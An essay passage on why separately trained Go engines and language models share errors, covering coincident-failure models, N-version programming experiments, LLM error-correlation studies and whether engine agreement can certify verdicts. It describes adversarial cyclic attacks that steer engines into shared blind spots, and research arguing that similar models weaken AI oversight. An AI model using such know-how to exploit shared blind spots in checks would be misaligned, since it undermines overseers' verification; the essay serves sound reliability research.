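Multiplying the two engines' failure rates is valid only if the failures are statistically independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, complain that early writers called the teams, their programs and the programs' failures all "independent", as if the failures would be independent because the teams were. KataGo and Leela Zero come from separate teams with separate code, but this doesn't show that their errors are independent.

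### Why separately built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why independent errors are so unlikely. They worked at NASA and were concerned with software for tasks such as flight control, but their model applies equally well to Go engines.

A very large number of engines could be trained by the same method, each with its own random starting network and its own self-play games. The difficulty of a position $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is the share of these engines that would misjudge it, which is also the chance that one picked at random would misjudge it.

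The model makes a generous assumption: for any particular position, whether one engine errs has no bearing on whether another does. Two engines picked at random are then both wrong about $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. To get the overall rate of coincident failure, average this over the positions $X$ that come up in play:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

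Here $E$ is the average and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between positions. The squared average is how often failures would coincide if they were independent. A variance can't be negative, so coincident failures are always at least that common. The two rates are equal only if every position that occurs is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, 60%. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. When one coin lands tails, the 60% condition becomes more likely, and so does tails on the other coin. Similarly, when one engine makes a mistake, the position is more likely to be a hard one, so a second engine is more likely to be wrong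 too.

Even two very accurate engines can have highly correlated errors if their few mistakes fall on the same hard positions.

Real engines may do worse than the formula predicts because they may not meet its assumption. Leela Zero, for example, may have picked up some of ELF OpenGo's mistakes from that engine's games.

### A worked example

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.9 for a class containing 0.1% of positions and 0.0001 for all others. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $\theta$ for Go engines.

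The average error rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0010$$

and the rate of coincident failure is

$$0.001 \times 0.9^2 + 0.999 \times 0.0001^2 \approx 0.00081$$

Each engine is therefore wrong about one position in 1,000, exactly as in the independence calculation. The table compares the two cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared rare class |
|---|---|---|
| One engine is wrong | 0.1% | 0.1% |
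| Both engines are wrong | 0.0001% | 0.081% |
| The engines disagree | 0.2% | 0.038% |
| An agreed verdict is wrong | 0.0001% | 0.081% |
| The second engine is wrong when the first is | 0.1% | 81% |

With the shared class, both engines fail together about 810 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Keeping only the verdicts on which both engines agree therefore lowers the error rate by only about a fifth, from 0.1% to 0.081%.

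The two engines also disagree less often than engines with independent errors would, because they share a blind spot. Someone who compared their verdicts without knowing the right answers might mistake the low disagreement rate for a sign of accuracy. Disagreements are still a useful warning, because about 47% of them occur in the rare class, which contains only 0.1% of positions.

Inside the rare class, both engines are wrong in 81% of positions and both are right in 1%, so they agree in 82% of positions, and about 98.8% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. Outside the class, about one agreed verdict in 100 million is wrong. The average error rate for agreed verdicts, 0.081%, is a poor estimate of the rate in either group.

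The engines' errors are independent within each group, because $\theta$ is constant there. They are correlated only when rare and ordinary positions are mixed. If we already know that a position is in the rare class, one engine's mistake doesn't change the probability that the other will be wrong.

### Building the second system differently

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to systems built by two different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance of coincident failure becomes

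$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X))$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is positive if positions that are harder than average for A also tend to be harder than average for B, and negative if they tend to be easier than average for B. If the two methods are the same, the covariance is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

When the covariance between two engines' errors is negative, they fail together less often than independent engines would. For example, suppose method B has a blind spot of the same size and severity as method A's, but the two share no positions. The engines are then both wrong on about one position in five million. If a tenth of the positions in A's rare class are also in B's, the rate rises to 81 in a million. The overlap would have to shrink to about a thousandth of the class before the pair did as well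 as independent engines.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. But they expect two different methods to have somewhat different difficulty functions, so using both should usually be better than using one twice, provided both are equally reliable on average.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer engine that also misjudged rings, so changing only the type of network does not fully remove the shared weakness.

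The second system can be useful even if it is less accurate than the first. Suppose a weak player misjudges 10% of ordinary positions but only 1% of those in the engine's rare class. The player and the engine would both be wrong on 0.0019% of positions, compared with 0.081% for two engines of the same kind. But they would disagree on about 10% of positions, nearly always because the player was wrong. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that a different method offers no advantage if it is so unreliable that it usually fails on the first method's hard cases too.

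Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing a system that is strong where another is known to be weak. KataGo's training on cyclic positions may have produced this kind of diversity by accident, since Leela Zero never had such training.

If every developer trained their engine on the same published ring positions, each engine would probably improve, but all of them might then have trouble with the same remaining rings. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

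### When an opponent chooses the positions

All the averages so far depend on how often each position comes up. An opponent who can steer the game changes those frequencies without changing either engine. The table shows what happens to agreed verdicts in the worked example as the rare class becomes more common.

| Share of positions in the rare class | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.081% |
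| 1% | 0.81% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 44.5% |
| 100% | 98.8% |

In the last row, the error rate of agreed verdicts depends only on $\theta$ inside the rare class. It is not affected by the engines' excellent record on ordinary positions, or by how rarely positions in the rare class arise without an opponent's help.

Littlewood and Strigini analyse the same problem in computer security. They show that when two intrusion detectors (programs that watch a network for attacks) run together, the covariance formula applies to the attacks that both miss. An average detection rate can be misleading because attackers control the mix of attacks, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack. The equivalent in Go would be to report error rates on ring positions separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

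Playing strength is also a kind of average, because an Elo rating summarises results against the opponents an engine has faced. Exploitability, the corresponding worst-case measure, is how much better the best possible opponent would do against the engine than against perfect play. Wang and colleagues note that exploitability cannot be calculated exactly for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. An adversary's results give only a lower limit, because a better adversary might win more often.

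Neither self-play nor years of public use for practice and analysis revealed much about KataGo's worst case, because large rings are as rare in ordinary games as in self-play. Wang and colleagues had expected Go engines to be hard to attack. The engines train against an opponent that is trying to win, so self-play should expose and correct the weaknesses that are easiest to find.

### Why a tenth engine adds little

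The usual argument for consulting many judges is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose the judges' errors are independent and each judge has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the number of judges increases (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties). If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of three judges is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

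*Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why this conclusion is too optimistic. Judges who vote by secret ballot and never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share misleading evidence or a way of reasoning. Separately trained engines can likewise share mistakes if they use similar networks and train on similar games.

The entry also describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and accuracy. Averaged over all positions, the engines in the worked example are highly accurate, but their errors aren't independent. Within any single position, their errors are independent by assumption, but if the position belongs to the rare class, each engine is right only 10% of the time, far below the one half that the theorem requires.

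As the number of engines grows, the share that is wrong about position $x$ approaches $\theta(x)$. If $\theta(x)$ is below one half, the majority will eventually be right, and if it is above one half, the majority will eventually be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee used this to derive the error rate of a very large majority:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P(\text{majority wrong}) = P\big(\theta(X) > \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\,P\big(\theta(X)=\tfrac12\big)$$

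In the worked example, this limit is 0.1%, the size of the rare class. The next table shows how the error rate changes as engines are added.

| Engines | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared rare class | All wrong, shared rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1000% | 0.1000% |
| 3 | 0.0003% | 0.0972% | 0.0729% |
| 5 | 0.000001% | 0.0991% | 0.0590% |
| 11 | Practically zero | 0.1000% | 0.0314% |

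A majority vote among three engines does slightly better than one engine, but adding more engines makes the vote worse again, because in the rare class one engine has a 10% chance of being right and a majority vote among many engines has almost none. Eckhardt and Lee also give examples in which an intermediate number of programs is best.

Correlation doesn't always have this effect. Kaniovski (2008) proved that adding members to a jury with positively correlated votes can reduce its reliability up to a certain size and improve it beyond that. The outcome depends on the pattern of correlation as well as its strength.

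Requiring unanimity helps more than taking a majority, but still not very much. Ten engines would all be wrong on about 0.035% of positions, roughly a third of the error rate of one engine. Reducing this to one in a million would take 66 engines, compared with two if their errors were independent. In the rare class, all ten engines would agree only about 35% of the time, but when they did, they would almost certainly be wrong.

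Adding systems is much more useful if no position is difficult for most of them. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs with an average failure rate of 0.02%, where no input had more than a 10% chance of making a randomly chosen program fail. A majority vote among 17 programs could then achieve a failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Correlation increased the number of programs needed in this case, but didn't limit how low the failure rate could go.

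Using different methods doesn't guarantee a better majority either. If one engine always fails on rings and ladders, another on ladders and large groups, and a third on large groups and rings, then two of the three fail on each kind of position. The majority is therefore wrong about all three kinds, while any single engine is wrong about only two. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best combination of methods for a majority-of-three system.

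### What the Go results reveal about difficulty

The transfer results show that several separately trained engines misjudge the same class of positions, and that an opponent can create them. They don't show how often these positions arise in ordinary play, which we would need to know to calculate how reliable agreement between engines is on average.

David Wu estimates that large, unsettled rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, which is the closest thing to a measurement. Their share of all positions would be lower, because each ring is on the board for only part of a game. Engines may also judge some rings correctly.

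If the rare class in the worked example were rarer, both engines would fail together less often, but their errors would still be far from independent. If the class contained one position in 100,000, both engines would be wrong about eight times in a million, nearly 700 times the rate that independence would give. Agreed verdicts inside the class would be wrong just as often as before.

The adversary's win rates don't measure $\theta$ inside the class either, because they also depend on how often the adversary can get the engine to form a ring. If someone used Leela Zero to check KataGo's judgement, the ring would already be on the board from KataGo's game. Leela Zero's chance of missing the danger in that position could be far higher than the adversary's 6.1% win rate against it.

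Wu's test positions are closer to this situation, and all three engines he tried misjudged them. But three is a very small sample. Even if the engines were a random sample of those trained by the same method, three failures out of three on a given position would give a 95% confidence interval for $\theta$ of about 29% to 100%.

This range includes values on both sides of one half, the threshold for whether a large majority would correct the mistake or repeat it. The failures of Tseng and colleagues' engines make a high value more plausible for at least some rings, but this evidence isn't conclusive because those engines used somewhat different methods and the adversary influenced which rings they faced.

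KataGo handles some ring positions correctly only with many more visits, so a difficulty measured with one amount of search may not apply with another. Two engines could also disagree simply because one searched further.

Estimating $\theta$ properly would require many separately trained engines and a sample of ordinary positions with known answers. Training that many strong engines would be very expensive, but researchers have counted coincident failures directly in large sets of small programs, which are cheaper to produce.

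## Measured coincident failures in other software and in language models

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often different Go engines misjudge the same positions. The closest measurements come from conventional programs and language models. In the best-known experiment, separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, and more accurate ones may do so more often. These results make correlated errors among Go engines more plausible, but they don't show how strong the correlation is.

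### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea behind N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the output that most versions produce. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

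The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate $p_i$ to work out the probability that at least two would fail on the same input:

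$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. If $K$ is the number of inputs, out of $n$, on which two or more programs failed, then under independence

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}$$

should follow a standard normal distribution. A value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% level.

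The observed value was 100.51. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. If the programs failed independently, this would be expected on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

In some pairs, one program failed on every input where the other failed. For example, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have shared less than one failure on average. But about 80% of individual failures happened on inputs that every other program handled correctly, so a second program would still have exposed most errors.

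The students didn't need to influence each other for this to happen. The test treats every input as equally likely to make a given program fail, so it will also reject independence if some inputs are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but all 37 were on inputs where the first program also failed. Two Go engines could likewise share a misjudgement but differ greatly in how often they lose games because of it.

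### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990. The critics called the work of the experiment's student programmers a "casual programming process", thought the testing inadequate, and considered the problem too small for the programs to differ much. In UCLA's own experiment with six versions of a flight-control program, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

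Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults had sometimes caused failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested independence.

They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment that produced 20 programs using a method closely related to UCLA's. The team that analysed the results, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This result answers the complaint about casual methods better than a defence of the original students could.

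In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate about 17-fold, from 700 inputs in a million for single programs to about 40. Based on the published failure rates, voting among independent programs would have reduced it more than 600-fold, to about one in a million. The difference matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for such systems.

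### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They kept the 1986 specification and used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

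Among pairs of programs from different agent systems where both failed at least once, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from a shortcut. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. This can fail when the points form an obtuse triangle, because a smaller circle also contains them. Similarly, David Wu suggested that Go networks count liberties with a simple method that works on most positions but fails on a particular class of them.

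Majority voting among three of the programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for over half of all failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that at least two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the models' instructions made almost no difference.

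Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, than on ordinary tests. This would fit the idea that systems tend to fail together on rare inputs, but much of the difference could come from the number of tests. There were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the overlap score that Nogueira and colleagues used rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same.

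### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For pairs of models, they measured how often the two chose the same option on questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
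|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance levels differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. On Hugging Face, every pair of models agreed more often than chance, and on Helm, 97.5% of pairs did.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not rates of coincident failure. For two Go engines judging who is winning, the equivalent figure would always be 100%, however independent their errors were, because there is only one wrong answer. The result is still relevant because it shows that language models share particular misconceptions and don't merely struggle with the same questions.

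Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on Helm and about 5 on Hugging Face.

The developers' names don't always reveal how closely two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the models. Similarly, outsiders can't check the origins of closed Go engines such as FineArt and Golaxy.

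### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

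Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had more similar errors.

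One possible explanation for the trend is that accurate models miss only the trickiest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. They also report that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine still misjudged rings.

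Tempting answers cause another problem for CAPA, because $c_{\text{exp}}$ assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimated the chance level for each pair from how often the other 36 models in their study converged on the same wrong answer. This is a fairer test of whether two models are unusually alike, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust their agreement, because agreement would hide a wrong answer that every model tends to pick.

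Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs would share errors. They compressed the models' replies to unrelated prompts and measured how much two models' replies had in common beyond length and the characters used. Pairs with less in common shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Majority voting in groups of five models chosen to be as different as possible on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in other groups of similar accuracy.

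More accurate models may not make more similar errors on every task. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models had more distinctive failures, and that the pairs of models with the most correlated failures were weak ones. Their study measured whether programs failed the same tests and left out problems that most models found very easy or very hard, whereas the other two studies compared answers to multiple-choice questions. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, so it is too early to conclude that Go engines' errors become more alike as the engines improve.

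Model family does not consistently predict shared errors either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.64 to 0.67, and models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors. Mistakes in the answer key can create false correlations, because models that give the same correct answer are all marked wrong. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, too few to explain most of the correlation.

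### When fifteen models vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't give a chance level for this figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm.

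The vote would still have ranked fifth in accuracy among the 15 models, which averaged about 75%. Weak models can't be the main reason it fell short of the best model, though counting them equally with the strong ones may have contributed. If 15 models with an average accuracy of 75% made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

Some of these shared errors have causes other than misconceptions about law. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received or to a court ruling issued after their training, and one had a contradictory answer option. Every model could fail such a question without having learned anything false, so a high rate of coincident failure does not by itself establish a shared blind spot.

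The comparison with Gemini also depends on knowing the correct answers. Someone who didn't know them would not know which model to follow, and might reasonably prefer the vote to a model chosen at random.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, developed a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with an opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim.

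The share of pairs in which both models accept both the true and the false claim is a lower bound on how often both accept a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues call it the consistency floor. For example, if both models accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one, the floor is 6%, while the real rate of shared error is 10%. The floor misses pairs in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones.

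The researchers measured how much the floor misses by comparing it with the true answers for 15 models. They examined the models' own yes-or-no answers and trained two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. One kind uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression. The table gives the proportion of all shared errors that the floor recovered.

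| Task | Models' answers | Mean-difference probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual statements | 98% | 77% | 48% |
| Whether one text implies another | 71% | 21% | 39% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 74% | 5% | 37% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 85% | 34% | 37% |

The first column makes the floor look better than it should because the models tended to accept almost any claim and so often contradicted themselves. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that the models accepted as many claims as the probes did, the floor recovered only 30–78% of the models' shared errors. A more consistent system leaves fewer contradictions to find, even if it is no more accurate.

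This limitation is serious for Go because an engine's value head gives a single estimate of who is winning. If it wrongly rates Black's ring as safe, it also rates White as losing. Two engines that make this mistake agree with each other, and each is consistent with itself, so asking them whether White is winning instead of Black would not reveal the error.

Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between the mean-difference probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The benefit was small because the probes erred so often that chance alone would have produced about half of their shared errors. Strong Go engines probably err much less often on ordinary positions, so chance would account for a much smaller share of their shared errors. Reducing the correlation between their errors could therefore help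 much more than it did here.

### How far the measurements carry over to Go

The main reason for caution is that language models learn from much of the same text, so many of them can pick up a mistake that is common in it. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible cause of their programs' similar failures. Go engines train mostly on games they generate themselves, so failures could be more correlated between language models than between separately trained engines.

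The 1986 experiment is closer to Go in this respect. The students could consult the same reference books but didn't copy their programs from a common source, and they still made the same mistakes. Correlated errors evidently don't require shared data. Go engines may have more in common than the students did, because they use nearly the same training method and their self-play games lack the same kinds of position.

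Ambiguous instructions are a less likely cause of coincident failures in Go. Ron and colleagues traced a few failures to a specification that could be read in two ways. The rules of Go define captures unambiguously, although engines can use different scoring rules.

None of these experiments had an opponent looking for inputs on which the systems would fail together. Knight and Leveson generated their inputs to match what Boeing staff considered realistic use, and the language-model studies used fixed sets of questions. The results of all these experiments are averages over such inputs, so they are more relevant to engines analysing ordinary games than to an engine under a cyclic attack.

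Researchers could make the missing measurement for at least a few engines, because the final networks of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are public, as are KataGo networks from before its training on rings. The difficult part would be assembling positions with reliably known outcomes, since using one of the engines to determine the outcomes would hide the mistakes it shares with the others.

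## Whether agreement between engines can certify a judgement

Agreement between Go engines is good evidence about ordinary positions, but it can't certify a judgement by itself. Engines with a shared blind spot can agree on a wrong judgement, and this looks the same as agreement on a right one. Several other checks can expose such an error, but only an exact proof can rule one out. Whole-board proofs so far cover only boards much smaller than those where the cyclic attack works.

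### What certification would require

To certify a verdict is to put a limit on its chance of being wrong. The limit must apply to a stated set of positions, and it must hold without a person or an exact solution checking that particular verdict. If two engines agree about who is winning, the claim has the form

$$P(\text{verdict wrong} \mid \text{engines agree}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for positions drawn from } D$$

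where $\varepsilon$ is the promised error rate and $D$ is a way of picking positions, such as taking one at random from each game on a server.

The choice of $D$ matters because a trained engine doesn't change. Apart from some randomness in its search, it is either right or wrong about a given position, so its error rate depends mainly on which positions arise. An opponent who finds one position that both engines misjudge can steer towards it in every game. A certificate that covers such opponents has to hold for every $D$ they can produce.

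Testers can certify agreed verdicts for a fixed $D$ if they know the right answers for a sample. For example, if they check 2,995 agreed verdicts picked at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. That limit also applies to new positions picked in the same way.

Without any known answers, agreement between engines puts no useful limit on their rate of shared error. Gorbett and colleagues proved this for pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. The rate at which two models accept the same false claim can be as low as their rate of shared self-contradiction, or as high as the rate at which they accept any claim in common. A Go engine's value head never accepts both claims in a pair, so the lower limit is zero. If two engines agree on 99.9% of positions, their verdicts alone are compatible with any rate of shared error from zero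 to 99.9%. The high figure is not credible for strong engines because of their record of winning games, but that record is separate evidence from their agreement.

### The case for relying on agreement

On most positions, people have nothing better to consult than a strong engine. KataGo plays far above the level of the best humans, so a professional who disagrees with it about an ordinary position is probably wrong. When a player uses engines to review a finished game, no opponent is choosing positions to exploit the engines, and large unsettled rings of stones are rare.

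A second engine is cheap to consult. If the two disagree about who is winning under the same rules, one of them must be wrong, and nobody needs to know the answer to notice. Gorbett and colleagues measure this benefit as the share of the more accurate system's errors that the other system exposes by disagreeing:

$$C = 1 - \frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{\min(p_1, p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. In the earlier worked example, where most engines misjudge a rare class containing 0.1% of positions, $C$ is only 19% overall. But $C$ is 99.99% on all other positions, so a second engine would expose almost every mistake there.

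Comparing engines works especially well for finding faults peculiar to one of them. Wang and colleagues accidentally created such a fault when they stopped KataGo from passing too early. Their patch sometimes forces it to move in a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. In one example, the unpatched KataGo passed as Black and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play into the standoff and lost by 25.5. The team found the fault when another adversary began setting up such positions, a strategy that beat only the patched version. Comparing the two versions' moves would have revealed it at once, even though they use the same network.

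Supporters of agreement can also accept that existing engines share a blind spot and propose a better panel of engines. KataGo has now trained on rings and Leela Zero has not, so KataGo may catch some of Leela Zero's mistakes. Adding attention to a convolutional network also reduced its errors on rings. Supporters can argue that if developers keep making engines less alike, the engines' remaining errors should overlap less.

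### Why cyclic positions defeat the argument

Separately trained engines are vulnerable to the same attack, although a person can easily see the danger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could defend against their cyclic attacks virtually every time. The defender only has to capture the bait inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring, and the bait has few liberties and cannot survive on its own.

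Tseng and colleagues turn this into a standard they call human robustness. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can let a person of ordinary skill choose some of the engine's moves. The engine fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. None of the engines they tested passed.

The imaginary observer matters because, in practice, someone has to know when to ask a human player. An amateur can solve the position once someone points it out, but agreement between two engines does not show that it needs checking.

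The engines' confidence gives no warning either. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in which their first adversary tried to get KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. In every game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86 points.

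The proposal for a more varied panel is harder to dismiss, but people could easily overestimate the panel's variety, as the transformer engine shows. That engine seemed to resist the unchanged adversary but lost most of its games to a version of the adversary trained against it. Engines may seem to have different weaknesses only because nobody has yet trained an adversary against each of them.

### The missing measurement

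No published table appears to show how several teams' engines evaluate the same cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues compared only KataGo networks on nearly identical boards. David Wu's test positions involved three other engines, but he published no figures.

The closest comparison is between the hybrid and convolutional networks that Ju and colleagues trained on human games. From the same starting positions, the hybrid lost 23.91% of its games to the cyclic adversary, about a third as many as the convolutional network. The paper doesn't report how the losses were distributed over the positions, so the two networks could have failed together anywhere from never to 23.91% of the time, depending on how much their losses overlapped.

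The evidence that the stronger engines misjudge the same positions is therefore mostly indirect. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the transformer have each lost games through a ring, so each misjudges some rings. But those rings arose in different games, and the results don't show how often one engine would have correctly judged a ring that another misjudged.

### Letting one engine search for longer

When someone with only one engine checks its verdict by letting it search longer, the engine still uses the same value head to evaluate positions and the same policy head to guide which moves it explores. Unlimited search would eventually find the right move in any position, so the usefulness of this check depends on how much of the two heads' error a practical amount of search can correct.

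Wang and colleagues tested how KataGo's choice of move changed with more search in ten positions, each the last chance to win a game that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Fixed positions avoid a problem with win rates, which might improve with more search only because the engine forms fewer rings or plays moves that the adversary did not predict.

| Visits | Correct move | Losing move | Inconclusive move |
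|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the outcome. More search clearly helped, though not steadily. In one position, KataGo chose the correct move with 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one with 100,000, and the correct one again with 250,000.

The number of moves before the capture doesn't fully explain how much search KataGo needs. The team also tested six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake. KataGo solved five of them with 500,000 visits, but in the sixth it chose wrongly even with a million visits and needed 2.5 million.

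The ten games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The finished adversary set deeper traps. The team took five random games in which the finished adversary had beaten KataGo with a million visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions when given a billion visits.

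A billion visits is about 100 times what engines typically use in tournaments against each other. At 10 million visits an hour, one such move would take more than four days. Anyone who used the longer search as a second opinion would still have got a losing move in every case.

Five positions are a small sample, and they all came from games KataGo had lost. The true share of similar positions that a billion visits can't solve could be as low as 48%. Even that is far too high for longer search to certify verdicts when an opponent chooses the positions.

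### What other checks can guarantee

A check can be excellent at finding errors and still guarantee very little when it finds none.

| Check | If it finds a problem | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
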